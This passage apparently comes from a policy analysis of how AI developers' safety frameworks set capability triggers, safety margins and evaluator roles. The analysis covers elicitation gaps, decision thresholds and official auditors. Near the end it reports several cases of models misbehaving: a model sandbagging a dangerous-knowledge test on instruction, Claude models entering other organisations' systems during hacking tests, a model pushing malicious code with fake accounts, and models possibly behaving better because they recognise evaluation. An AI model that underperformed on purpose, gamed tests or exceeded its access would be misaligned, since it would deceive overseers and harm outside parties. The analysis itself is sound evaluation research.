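Google may also change an alert threshold after a model has reached it. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, which usually involves stronger precautions. If Google finds that the risks are acceptable and that the model is still far from the Critical level, the plan may instead include "updating the alert threshold". This can be reasonable, because an alert is supposed to start an investigation, and one that goes off for every new model soon becomes useless. It also lets Google reset an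 inconvenient alert, but the more serious problem is that outsiders can't judge whether a change was justified unless Google publishes the old value, the new one and the evidence from the closer assessment.

Google tries to test its models with "appropriate" scaffolds, computing power and other aids, based on the systems people are likely to build with them. This gives its testers more discretion than OpenAI's commitment to use the best scaffolds available. Google acknowledges that attackers may put far more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than its testers do, so its evaluations need to be conservative.

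Google's framework makes an exception for the ability to speed up AI research. Google doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder at this than it does, so it may also use its own progress as evidence. This is reasonable, since the elicitation gap (the difference between the capability tests measure and what a determined user could get from the model) should be small when the developer is also the most motivated user. The same approach wouldn't work for biological weapons, because the developer has no comparable experience of using the model for that task.

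Google normally gives a new frontier model a full assessment, including dangerous-capability tests, before its first release. For later versions, it first checks whether capabilities have increased materially, using information such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if the increase could seriously weaken its case that the risks are acceptable. If the old version's benchmark scores came from a better scaffold than the new version's, a real improvement could look like no change.

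If Google wrongly concludes from the full assessment that a model has reached none of the framework's levels, it will treat the risk as acceptable for further development and release. Google admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it gives no formula for combining conflicting test results.

### Why Anthropic stopped naming decisive tests

Anthropic has moved further from fixed triggers than OpenAI or Google. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic requires a strong argument based on the available evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold, and declines to specify in advance which evaluations would settle the question.

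This change came after Anthropic's tests became inconclusive. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft and misuse, known as ASL-3, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Anthropic had used its tests to rule out the relevant threshold for every earlier model, but could not do so for this one.

When Anthropic introduced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it explained that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests it could run. It could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time a trial ends.

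An argument can include facts that a trigger score leaves out, such as a weak scaffold or a test that has become too easy. It also gives the developer less reason to look for a configuration that scores 79% when the trigger is 80%. But outsiders have no fixed standard for judging the developer, which gathers the evidence, writes the argument and decides whether it is strong enough.

The same wide range of scores can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a model's scores on a weapons test range from 58% to 73% across evaluators, and experts disagree about what even 73% would mean. If the developer must show that the risk is low, it will probably fail and have to apply the precautions. If the precautions apply only once someone has shown that the risk is high, the developer can continue without them.

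### Margins and reference models in the EU Code

The EU Code explicitly commits developers to allow for measurement error. Under Measure 4.1 of the safety chapter, developers normally define measurable tiers of risk by what a model can do. They then apply a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Developers choose the size of the margin, but it must take into account that testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, that similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past, and that the model's capabilities may improve after the test.

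The OpenAI framework published in May is also the company's public summary for the Code. It divides cybersecurity into three tiers, and its descriptions of the upper two closely follow the High and Critical levels. It mentions safety margins but doesn't specify their size in points, so a reader can't tell whether a model scoring five points below a trigger would count as reaching it.

Appendix 3 of the Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what the relevant attackers could achieve, which may mean more computing power, better scaffolds or further training. It also lists repeated runs under different conditions, such as different prompts, as one sign of a rigorous evaluation. A developer that follows this advice would find part of the spread in scores between configurations itself. In most cases, the developer must also have independent evaluators test the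 model.

Appendix 2 lets a developer do less work on a new model that is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks have already been assessed and accepted. One condition is that the new model does not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. This condition uses scores to compare the two models, not to measure how dangerous they are, so a plain configuration would be adequate if it lowered both scores equally.

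On ARC-AGI-3, however, the standard harness lowered some models' scores much more than others'. A new model that depends heavily on its scaffold could match the reference model in a plain setup and easily beat it in a good one. Testing both models in at least two setups would reveal this and take far less work than the full assessment the developer hopes to avoid.

### Policies that name a benchmark score

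Some companies have written benchmark scores into their safety policies. In 2024 Magic, a company that develops coding models, committed to putting a full set of dangerous-capability tests in place once one of its models exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. In its 2025 framework, xAI, the developer of Grok, made release conditional on a model being dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark.

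A trigger set at a named benchmark score is easy for outsiders to check and leaves the developer little room for excuses. It is also the kind of trigger most affected by the differences described in earlier sections. LiveCodeBench, for example, regularly adds new problems, so 50% on one edition isn't equivalent to 50% on another. If the policy doesn't specify the edition and configuration, two honest teams can disagree about whether the model has reached the trigger. If it does, better scaffolds may soon make that configuration a poor guide to what users can do with the model.

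OpenAI's biology triggers have the same weakness, but less depends on each one because a score above the threshold only starts a review. A named score is best used for a similar purpose, such as requiring the developer to run better tests, which is how Magic used it.

In November 2026, OpenAI called for limits that all developers would share. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes a second principle, that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has urged rival companies to adopt perplexity as the measure of progress, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

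Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token N)] )

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. A better model has a lower value.

Measuring capability by perplexity would avoid many of the usual disagreements, because there is no answer to extract, no refusal to count and no scaffold to choose. Evaluators would still have to agree on the text and on a common unit such as the byte, since models divide text into tokens differently. The larger problem is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model can do with tools and memory. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled without any change to the model's weights, so its perplexity would have stayed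 the same. Like training compute, perplexity could indicate when a developer should run more thorough tests, but it couldn't replace them.

Downes raises a different objection, that the proposal amounts to having no limits. OpenAI does describe the limits as "evolving", and a shared measure would not by itself determine where developers should stop.

### When an outside score is higher

The invented example from the previous section shows how much the frameworks leave to judgment. Evaluators A to E scored the same model at 58, 62, 66, 71 and 73%. Suppose the trigger score is 70% and the developer is C, whose own result is 66%.

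Under OpenAI's process, C's score would be below the indicative threshold, and the advisory group could decide that no further action was needed. The group is supposed to consider the "totality of available evidence", which would include the results from D and E if it knew about them. But the framework doesn't require the group to search for outside scores, and it doesn't specify how much weight they should have. Under Google's framework, C might commission further analysis or decide that its alert threshold already left enough margin. Under Anthropic's, C would have to explain why the two higher scores didn't undermine its argument.

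The EU Code gives C a reason to prefer some configurations to others. A's original run would not count as state-of-the-art elicitation because its output limit was low. With A's corrected score of 71%, three of the five evaluators' scores would be above the trigger.

OpenAI's own assumption that every score is a lower bound leads to a stricter conclusion. Averaging the five scores then makes little sense, because a weak test doesn't cancel out the evidence from a stronger one. The highest valid score is the most informative, and here it is E's 73%. C should make a small allowance for luck, because with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five equally good runs would be about 1.7 points too high on average. That would lower E's score to about 71%, which is still above the trigger.

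C could still reject E's result if the questions had leaked or E's extractor had counted wrong answers as correct, but C would need E's saved outputs to check.

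## How to set a conservative trigger

If the trigger score in that example were 80% instead of 70%, none of the five scores would reach it, and C could truthfully report that everyone who tested the model had found it below the trigger. But a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and a developer needs an upper bound to decide whether to go without precautions.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testing can't establish that upper bound, because nobody can tell whether a better method would reveal more capability. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several. A developer that had added a 20-point margin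 to the first score would have assumed 25%, which is 46 points below the single-attempt score.

The standard for misuse is easier because evaluators only have to get more out of a model than attackers could, rather than find everything it could ever do. This may be possible if evaluators have something attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. They lose that advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that a developer probably can't find testers to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, so it also has to forecast and monitor improvements. An upper estimate is therefore possible, but only for particular attackers over a limited period.

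AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's 2025 framework for calling scores a lower bound without adding a safety buffer for what better elicitation would find. A developer can build such a buffer from separate parts:

upper estimate = best valid score + allowance for chance + elicitation gap + expected gains before the next test

### Starting from the best valid score

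The best valid score is the highest score left after checks for leaked answers and scoring faults. Under METR's example guidelines (2024), evaluators should use the highest-scoring version of the model and scaffold, then read the failed attempts. Some failures are "spurious", such as a refusal or a prompt that the software cut short. Evaluators should fix these and rerun the task, or count it as a success. If six of E's 54 wrong answers were refusals and were counted as successes, E's score would rise from 73% to 76%.

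A failure counts as real if the model reasoned wrongly about a hard technical point and the evaluators had already tried to fix that weakness on practice tasks. Other cases are less clear. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would help on that task and hurt on others. METR lets evaluators either treat such a failure as spurious or make a reasonable attempt to fix it on practice tasks. METR describes its categories as informed guesses that it has not tested in experiments.

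The allowance for chance is the easiest part to calculate. E's 73% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.1 points. Only underestimating E's true score matters here, so the developer can use a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is 73 + 1.645 × 3.1, or about 78%.

### Measuring the elicitation gap

The most direct way to estimate the elicitation gap is to have a second team try to beat the first team's score. METR suggests this check, and also suggests that evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. How hard the second team should try depends on how sophisticated the attackers are. According to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), limited effort may be enough for unsophisticated attackers, while the most demanding standard is to continue until no known approach would predictably improve the score by much.

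The developer can extrapolate to larger token budgets, since each doubling tends to raise success on hacking tasks by a similar amount. If going from 10 to 20 million tokens adds three points, going to 40 million should add about three more, as long as the trend holds. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The developer can often afford to run the larger test. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so five attempts at each of 71 exercises would cost around $3,550.

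The developer can also look at how much elicitation raised earlier models' scores. The Frontier Model Forum considers this possible when a new model is only a small improvement on the last one, but recommends more experiments when the improvement is large.

Recent measurements of the gap vary widely. Earlier sections described a 37-point difference between harnesses for GPT-6 Astra, and average gains of about 12 points across six models from larger token budgets on two benchmarks. The gain on FrontierMath was 11.7 ± 11.0 points, so a margin equal to the average would have been much too small for some models. On simulated network attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which takes no technical skill, produced gains of up to 59%.

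A test can be insensitive to one kind of elicitation and sensitive to another. Extra tokens added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, but McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit more than one answer added about 14 points on each. (As with pass@k, that gain is realistic only for users who can recognize a good answer.)

There is also evidence of small gaps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model hit its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, yet a much larger budget hardly improved its success rate. Running out of tokens therefore doesn't prove that more tokens would help. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that strong agents were often worse at machine-learning engineering with elaborate scaffolds, such as search trees, separate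 planners or several workers, than in a plain coding session. The paper's hypothesis is that developers now train models to do what scaffolds used to do for them. If so, the part of the gap that comes from scaffolds should shrink, although Astra's scores show that it hasn't disappeared.

Older results fit this explanation. In tests of GPT-4 agents, METR (2024) found that OpenAI's training after the initial stage raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, to 30%. METR's better tools and prompts then added eight points, a gain that was not statistically significant. Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) and found that most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

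No single margin suits every test. Five points may be reasonable after a second team has tried hard to raise the model's score and gained little, but would be far too small for a model run only in a basic scaffold. Developers don't always explain which situation applies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one policy 50% on this point because the policy listed elicitation methods without showing that they matched what attackers could do.

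### Gains before the next test

If a developer tests every six months, its estimate has to hold for six months, so it must allow for better prompts and tools and, if the model is still in training, for improvements to the model itself.

Past progress gives a rough figure for the allowance. On AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is 0.45 steps a month, so an allowance for six months of progress would be 2.7 steps, or about 8% of the total.

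Such forecasts can be badly wrong. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded the projections. Over six months, task length would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the first rate and 2.4 at the second. Testing more often reduces the problem because each forecast covers less time. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, calls for a new assessment at least every six months and whenever a model uses four times the effective training compute of the last one assessed.

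### When to act

An upper estimate still leaves open how cautious to be. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the capability threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the developer takes precautions, it wastes F when the model turns out to be safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × M. Precautions are the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

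p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should act when p is above 1/20, or 5%.

Doctors have had this rule for almost 50 years. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) recommends using it backwards when the harms are hard to quantify. For example, doctors should treat a patient with a 20% chance of disease if failing to treat a sick patient would be more than four times as bad as treating a healthy one. A developer could do the same. It may be unable to quantify the harm of a biological attack, but it can probably say whether an attack would be more than four times as bad as a three-month delay.

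The harm from a miss also depends on how the developer releases the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates expected harm by multiplying the yearly number of attempted attacks by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtracting the harm that would occur without AI. It scales the result by the model's exposure, which is 1 for a public programming interface, below 1 for restricted access and possibly above 1 for downloadable weights. If M is 19 times F for a public interface, and publishing the weights would triple the expected harm, the point for action would fall from 5% to 1.7%.

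These costs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values for cyberattacks as illustrative and found too little evidence to propose a number for biology. One estimate they use puts yearly cybercrime damage at $500 billion, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the cost of a miss were equally uncertain, a 5% rule might need to be anywhere from 2.6% to 21%. Developers who use the formula can still disagree about the costs, but they have to reveal what they assume.

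The test result affects the decision by changing p. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result lowers it. Suppose a developer starts with p at 10% and gets no harmful replies to 520 prompts. If a dangerous model would give a harmful reply to one prompt in 100, and an acceptable model to one in 200, p falls to 0.8%. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, p falls only to 7.9%, because a dangerous model would often have passed too. Under a 5% rule, the developer could go without precautions in the first case but not in the second.

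### The five evaluators again

Suppose a developer sets the trigger at 80%, the score that experts think matches the capability threshold, so the trigger has no safety margin of its own. The developer's decision can then depend on which summary of the five scores (58, 62, 66, 71 and 73%) it compares with the trigger.

| Summary | Value (%) | Reaches 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five scores | 66 | No |
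| Best score | 73 | No |
| Top of the 95% confidence interval for the mean | 74 | No |
| One-sided 95% bound on the best score | 78 | No |
| The same bound plus a 5-point elicitation margin | 83 | Yes |
| Top of the 95% prediction interval | 85 | Yes |

Weak tests pull down the mean and its interval, so they are the wrong basis for the trigger. The best score avoids that problem, and its 95% bound also allows for luck. But using that bound still assumes that nobody could run the test better than E did.

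A 95% bound suits a developer who thinks a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm. One who thinks it is 99 times as costly should use a 99% bound, which is just over 80% and would trigger action even without an elicitation margin. (Reading a bound as a probability is an approximation, since it ignores whatever else the developer knows about the model.)

The elicitation margin has a much larger effect than the choice of bound. Based on E's score alone, the chance that the true figure is above 80% is about 1%, but it rises to about 26% if better elicitation would add five points. A developer who wants to avoid precautions has more to gain from arguing for a smaller margin than from disputing anything else in the calculation, so it should have to show evidence for the margin it proposes.

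The prediction limit of 85% also triggers action, but it is an awkward basis for a rule because a bad test can raise it. If A's setup had been worse and scored 38% instead of 58%, the limit would have risen to 105%. Repairing A's fault lowers the limit from 85% to 82%. A wide interval is a good reason to find out why evaluators disagree, but a trigger should depend on the best valid test.

### Selection and double counting

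The best of several scores is partly due to luck, which added about 1.7 points in the earlier calculation. Subtracting that from E's score before adding the other allowances lowers the final estimate from 83% to about 82%, so C should still act.

The correction should cover only the variation between identical runs. If C instead treated the whole 6.2-point standard deviation between evaluators as luck, it would subtract about 7 points, return to the mean of 66%, and dismiss E's better configuration as chance. The cleanest solution is to run E's setup again, because nobody has selected the new score for being high, so it needs no correction.

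Margins can also overlap. The prediction limit already includes differences between configurations, so adding an elicitation margin to it counts some of them twice. A developer also double-counts if it lowers the trigger to allow for weak elicitation and then raises the score for the same reason. Better scaffolds may be counted in both the elicitation gap and the expected gains before the next test.

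Adding up worst cases can make the safety margin too large. Suppose chance could raise or lower a score by 5 points, elicitation will probably add 5 but could add 10, and progress before the next test will probably add 3 but could add 8. The worst cases sum to 23 points, but all three are unlikely to happen together. If they are independent, the developer should start with the expected gains, which total 8 points. Each worst case is 5 points above its expected value, so the developer should then add √(5² + 5² + 5²), or about 8.7, for a margin of about 17 points. The simple sum is closer to the truth if the errors have a common cause, for instance if the model is unusually good at using tools.

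### The case against large margins

Some researchers want triggers far below the danger point. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends setting the self-replication threshold "several levels prior" to the point where a model can copy itself. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) also recommends conservative margins, because tests can miss a model's abilities.

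A large margin soon makes every new model trigger precautions, and then the test no longer helps anyone decide which models need them. With 23 points added, any model that scores at least 57% would reach the 80% trigger, including the example model on A's faulty test. Tests eventually become too easy anyway, as Anthropic's biology tests did, but a large margin makes them stop being useful sooner.

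Most alarms would also be false. If a developer acts whenever p reaches 5%, 19 out of 20 alarms right at that limit will be false. This follows from the assumption that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, but false alarms still cause unnecessary delays, restrictions and monitoring. People may also start to ignore alarms, which would make the next miss more likely.

Frequent alarms also put pressure on companies to weaken their thresholds. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts a weaker trigger, its competitors face pressure to match it. They also note that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy left its cyberattack threshold undecided and that version 3.0 dropped the category. They don't link these changes to false alarms, but the changes show how easily a company can drop a voluntary threshold.

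Changing a threshold is sometimes right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that thresholds will change because society adapts as AI improves. For example, better defences against phishing would make a model that writes phishing emails less dangerous. A change is easier to trust when the developer announces it before the next model's results are available and bases it on evidence that society has adapted.

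METR's template would make it harder for developers to shrink their safety margin unnoticed. They would publish an early warning score, below which they are confident that a model hasn't reached the threshold, and their best estimate of how a model at the threshold would score. The safety margin is the difference between the two.

### Graduated precautions and deeper tests

The objections to large margins are strongest when one trigger sets off every precaution. A developer can instead apply the cost rule to each precaution separately. Suppose a miss costs 95 units and any one of the precautions would prevent it. If the cost of taking a precaution unnecessarily is 1 unit for further testing, 5 for extra monitoring and 40 for a delayed release, the developer should test further when p is above 1%, add monitoring above 5% and delay the release above 30%. With p at 26%, as in the example with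 the elicitation margin, C would test further and add monitoring but would not delay the release.

Medicine uses a similar system. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, a doctor does nothing, and above the higher one, the doctor treats without further tests. Between them, the doctor investigates. METR's template likewise starts with cheap benchmarks and deliberately low trigger scores. A model that reaches a trigger score goes on to a more intensive assessment, so a wide margin has little downside at that first stage.

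Deeper testing works less well when it is slow or inconclusive, as Anthropic's laboratory trial was. The developer therefore needs to decide in advance what happens while it waits for results. If work continues as before, the first alarm has changed little, but applying full precautions would make a false alarm burdensome. A reasonable compromise is to start with the less burdensome precautions and set a deadline after which the stricter ones apply unless the new tests have lowered p.

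Graduated precautions also depend on dangerous abilities arriving gradually. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that developers replace broad thresholds with a standard list of precursor abilities, which would give them more points at which to act. Barnett and Thiergart object that a precursor may appear at the same time as the ability it should warn of. A better elicitation method could unlock both at once, as the new scaffold might have done for a developer watching GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5%.

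Steps that the developer can't undo need wider margins. A company can withdraw a hosted model when it discovers misuse, but it can't withdraw published or stolen weights. This is why AI Lab Watch considers the stakes of misuse relatively low for hosted models. Developers therefore have to secure weights against theft before they are sure they need to, even if a limited release to known customers can go ahead with a smaller margin.

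### When the test misses the danger

A margin helps only if more dangerous models tend to score higher. Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous, and a test's scores are unrelated to the danger. A trigger that flags 20 models will catch two of the dangerous ones on average. Lowering it to flag 50 will catch an average of five, along with 45 safe models. The only way to be sure of catching all ten is to flag every model, which doesn't require a test.

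Real tests are rarely that bad, but an average score can hide how a model does on the hardest tasks. For example, a benchmark might have 150 easy tasks and 50 hard ones that resemble a real attack. A model that solves 99% of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones would score 74%, and so would a model that solves 95% of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones. Only the second could sometimes carry out the attack, but no margin in points would distinguish them. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests measuring capability by the difficulty at which a model's success rate falls to a set level, such as 10%, which would separate the two models.

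Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, says that danger often comes from a combination of skills. A model that can only write targeted phishing emails can't attack a large corporate network on its own. The risk is much greater if it can also exploit flaws and move from one machine to another, even at a basic level. The Frontier Model Forum says attackers can also combine models, using one for ideas and another for practical details. Each model could score well below its trigger when tested separately.

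Kaur therefore treats representativeness as a requirement that adding prompts cannot meet. Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure something convenient, such as a blood marker, instead of survival. The marker is useful only if it predicts survival in the patients concerned. For a weapons test, the comparable evidence would come from trials showing that people who work with higher-scoring models get further with a harmless version of the task. If a written test did not predict those results, lowering the trigger would not solve the problem, and the developer would need a better test.

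A fixed margin also doesn't protect against deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell by about 16 points, three times the margin in the example. A larger margin would have covered that drop, but a model that is deliberately underperforming can lower its score further.

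## Whether one evaluator and one protocol should decide

A trigger based on the best valid score works only if someone decides which scores are valid. In the invented example, C, the developer, also judges whether E's 73% counts. A safety framework could take that decision away from C by naming a canonical evaluator, a single body or fixed protocol whose result is official.

### The case for an official score

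If the trigger is 70%, the five evaluators' scores (58, 62, 66, 71 and 73%) support either decision, and a developer that sees all five before choosing one to cite can report 58%. If the framework names the evaluator before testing, the developer loses that choice. It may still lobby for a lenient evaluator, but it has to do so before anyone knows the scores.

An official score also lets readers compare models. In the example, A's 58% and E's 73% come from the same model. If one company used A and its rival used E, readers would see a 15-point difference between two equally capable models.

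Developers benefit from a known rule too. They can plan their precautions around one test on one date, and their safety staff don't have to argue about which score to believe while colleagues wait to release the model. Outsiders can also check whether a company kept its word, which is hard when the company has promised only to weigh all the evidence.

One evaluator can assess several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot covering the same month for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot examined the risk from AI agents working inside those companies, and assessing that risk is probably harder to standardise than a benchmark score.

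### The May 2026 proposal

A proposal published in May 2026 would have outside auditors produce all the benchmark scores that companies publish with new models. At least a week before release, a company would give an auditor access to the model and list the tests it wanted. The auditor would run them using a standard method and commit to publishing the results at launch.

Under the proposal, several specialised auditors, for example one for biosecurity and another for coding, would be better than a single body. Ideally they would be nonprofits funded by AI companies, governments and donors. No auditor would depend on any one funder, and the companies would have no seats on its board.

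A company could also ask for its model to be tested with its own scaffold or tools. The auditor would then run both the standard setup and the company's, and report both scores. ARC Prize already does something similar with its two harnesses. A safety framework would still need a rule for which score counts, and it should be the higher one, provided that score is valid.

The proposal would need two changes to work for dangerous-capability tests. It lets the company choose the tests, so the company could leave out the one most likely to trigger precautions. A safety version would need a fixed list. It would also need to allow more than a week, which is too short for anything beyond automated tests. OpenAI needed 25 days after its first warning to reach a firm finding on Astra.

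The auditor would also have to confirm that the model it tested is essentially the one the company releases, and the proposal admits that this is difficult.

Joining would be voluntary. The proposal relies on embarrassment, because once one company accepted outside testing, the others' refusal would be conspicuous. It also suggests that governments and large customers could require outside testing before signing contracts. Until auditors are ready, companies could agree on shared methods for public benchmarks and sign a joint report of the results.

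### How far the crash-test comparison goes

The proposal's main precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. They initially attacked the tests as too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Euro NCAP has changed its tests repeatedly since then and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

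This approach works well for ordinary benchmarks, where a high score also helps sales. On a test of weapons knowledge, the developer may prefer a low score, so it doesn't have the same commercial reason to take part.

Preparing for the test also affects cars and AI models differently. A manufacturer that strengthens a car for the official crash has at least made it safer in that kind of crash. A developer could train its model to refuse or fail the official questions but leave the dangerous ability in place for anyone who asked differently. An attacker would also search for a model's weakest point, and nothing in a crash test does that to a car. Euro NCAP is therefore a useful example of how to organise and update a testing programme, but it is weak evidence that passing an official test would make a model safe to release.

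The proposal also cites financial auditing. The United States established common accounting rules after the Great Depression, and in 2002 it created a board to oversee auditors. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI is ready for this kind of auditing, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

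That objection is strongest for questions about a model's intentions. It is weaker for hacking, because a working exploit proves the model's ability and an auditor can reproduce it. An official protocol is therefore more realistic for some capability thresholds than for a company's whole argument that its models are safe.

### How an official protocol fails

A protocol that fixes the scaffold will usually become outdated as models improve. For example, if Princeton's original scaffold for CORE-Bench had been the official one, it would have badly understated Claude Opus 4.5's ability. A fixed token budget has the same effect.

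An official evaluator's mistakes also affect every decision that depends on it. Suppose any evaluator has a 10% chance of an unnoticed fault that hides a dangerous ability. If five developers with dangerous models each use a different evaluator, and the faults are independent, the chance that all five miss the danger is one in 100,000. If they all use the official evaluator, it is 10%. The average number of misses is the same either way, but with one evaluator they happen together, and none of the developers takes the precautions.

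Such a fault would also be harder to notice. A and E found A's low output limit only because their scores disagreed. If A had been the official evaluator and nobody else had run the test, the model's official score would have been 58%.

In 2026, a configuration error spread through tests built by one evaluation partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during that partner's hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. This containment failure may not have changed any scores, but a scoring error could spread through a partner's tests just as easily.

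Developers can also train for a protocol they know. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) notes that benchmarks can dominate the behaviour of the whole field, and developers would put even more effort into an official benchmark with legal or commercial consequences. Cotra points out that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks, which test how models behave. Keeping the questions secret helps against leaks, but developers can still train on similar questions in the same format and scaffold.

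A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Britain's AISI and Anthropic both examined how Claude models behaved in hacking tests, and both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the models may have been more aware of being evaluated. Naming either organisation the official evaluator would not settle which explanation is right.

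### Independence, access and skill

An evaluator with no stake in the result can still lack the information, time or expertise to find a problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

METR meets that kind of financial test more easily than a broader one. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Part of the evidence for closeness comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

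These ties don't show that any of METR's findings are wrong, and METR has published conclusions that Anthropic would not have chosen. But the objection about authority would apply even to a completely independent evaluator, because the developer can proceed despite the evaluator's report until a framework specifies what happens when the two disagree.

An evaluator with deeper access may also be unable to publish what it learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. Others therefore had to rely more on METR's judgment, even though deeper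 access had given METR a better basis for it.

### Four ways to decide

The table applies four designs to the same five scores, with a trigger of 70%.

| Design | Result that counts | Who resolves a conflict | How the protocol changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official evaluator | Anything from 58% to 73%, depending on who is official | The official evaluator | In numbered versions, with older models rerun |
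| Several evaluators, highest valid result counts | 73% | A referee who checks validity | Each evaluator updates freely and one reference setup stays fixed |
| Standard run plus an open-ended attempt | The standard score for rankings, the higher valid score for the trigger | A referee who checks validity and effort | The standard run changes rarely, the open-ended attempt at any time |
| Developer testing with outside review | C's 66%, unless C accepts a correction | The developer | The developer changes it and the reviewer reports the effect |

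If one official evaluator decides, the result depends heavily on who is appointed, because three of the five evaluators would put the model below the trigger and two would put it above. This design resolves conflicts by ignoring the other evaluators' scores, which makes it predictable but means that E's stronger evidence has no effect. An appeal procedure would help. Anyone with a higher score could submit the setup and saved outputs, and the official evaluator would have to reproduce the result or explain what is wrong with it within a fixed time.

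When the protocol changes, the evaluator should rerun older models under the new version, and developers would have to keep those models available for it. Measuring the difference on one model and adding it to every older score fails when the change affects models differently. By Faisal's figures for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra gains 29.7 points when it moves from the standard harness to the adapter. Adding 29.7 points to Gemini 4 Argon's standard score of 49.8% gives 79.5%, just below an 80% trigger, but Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter.

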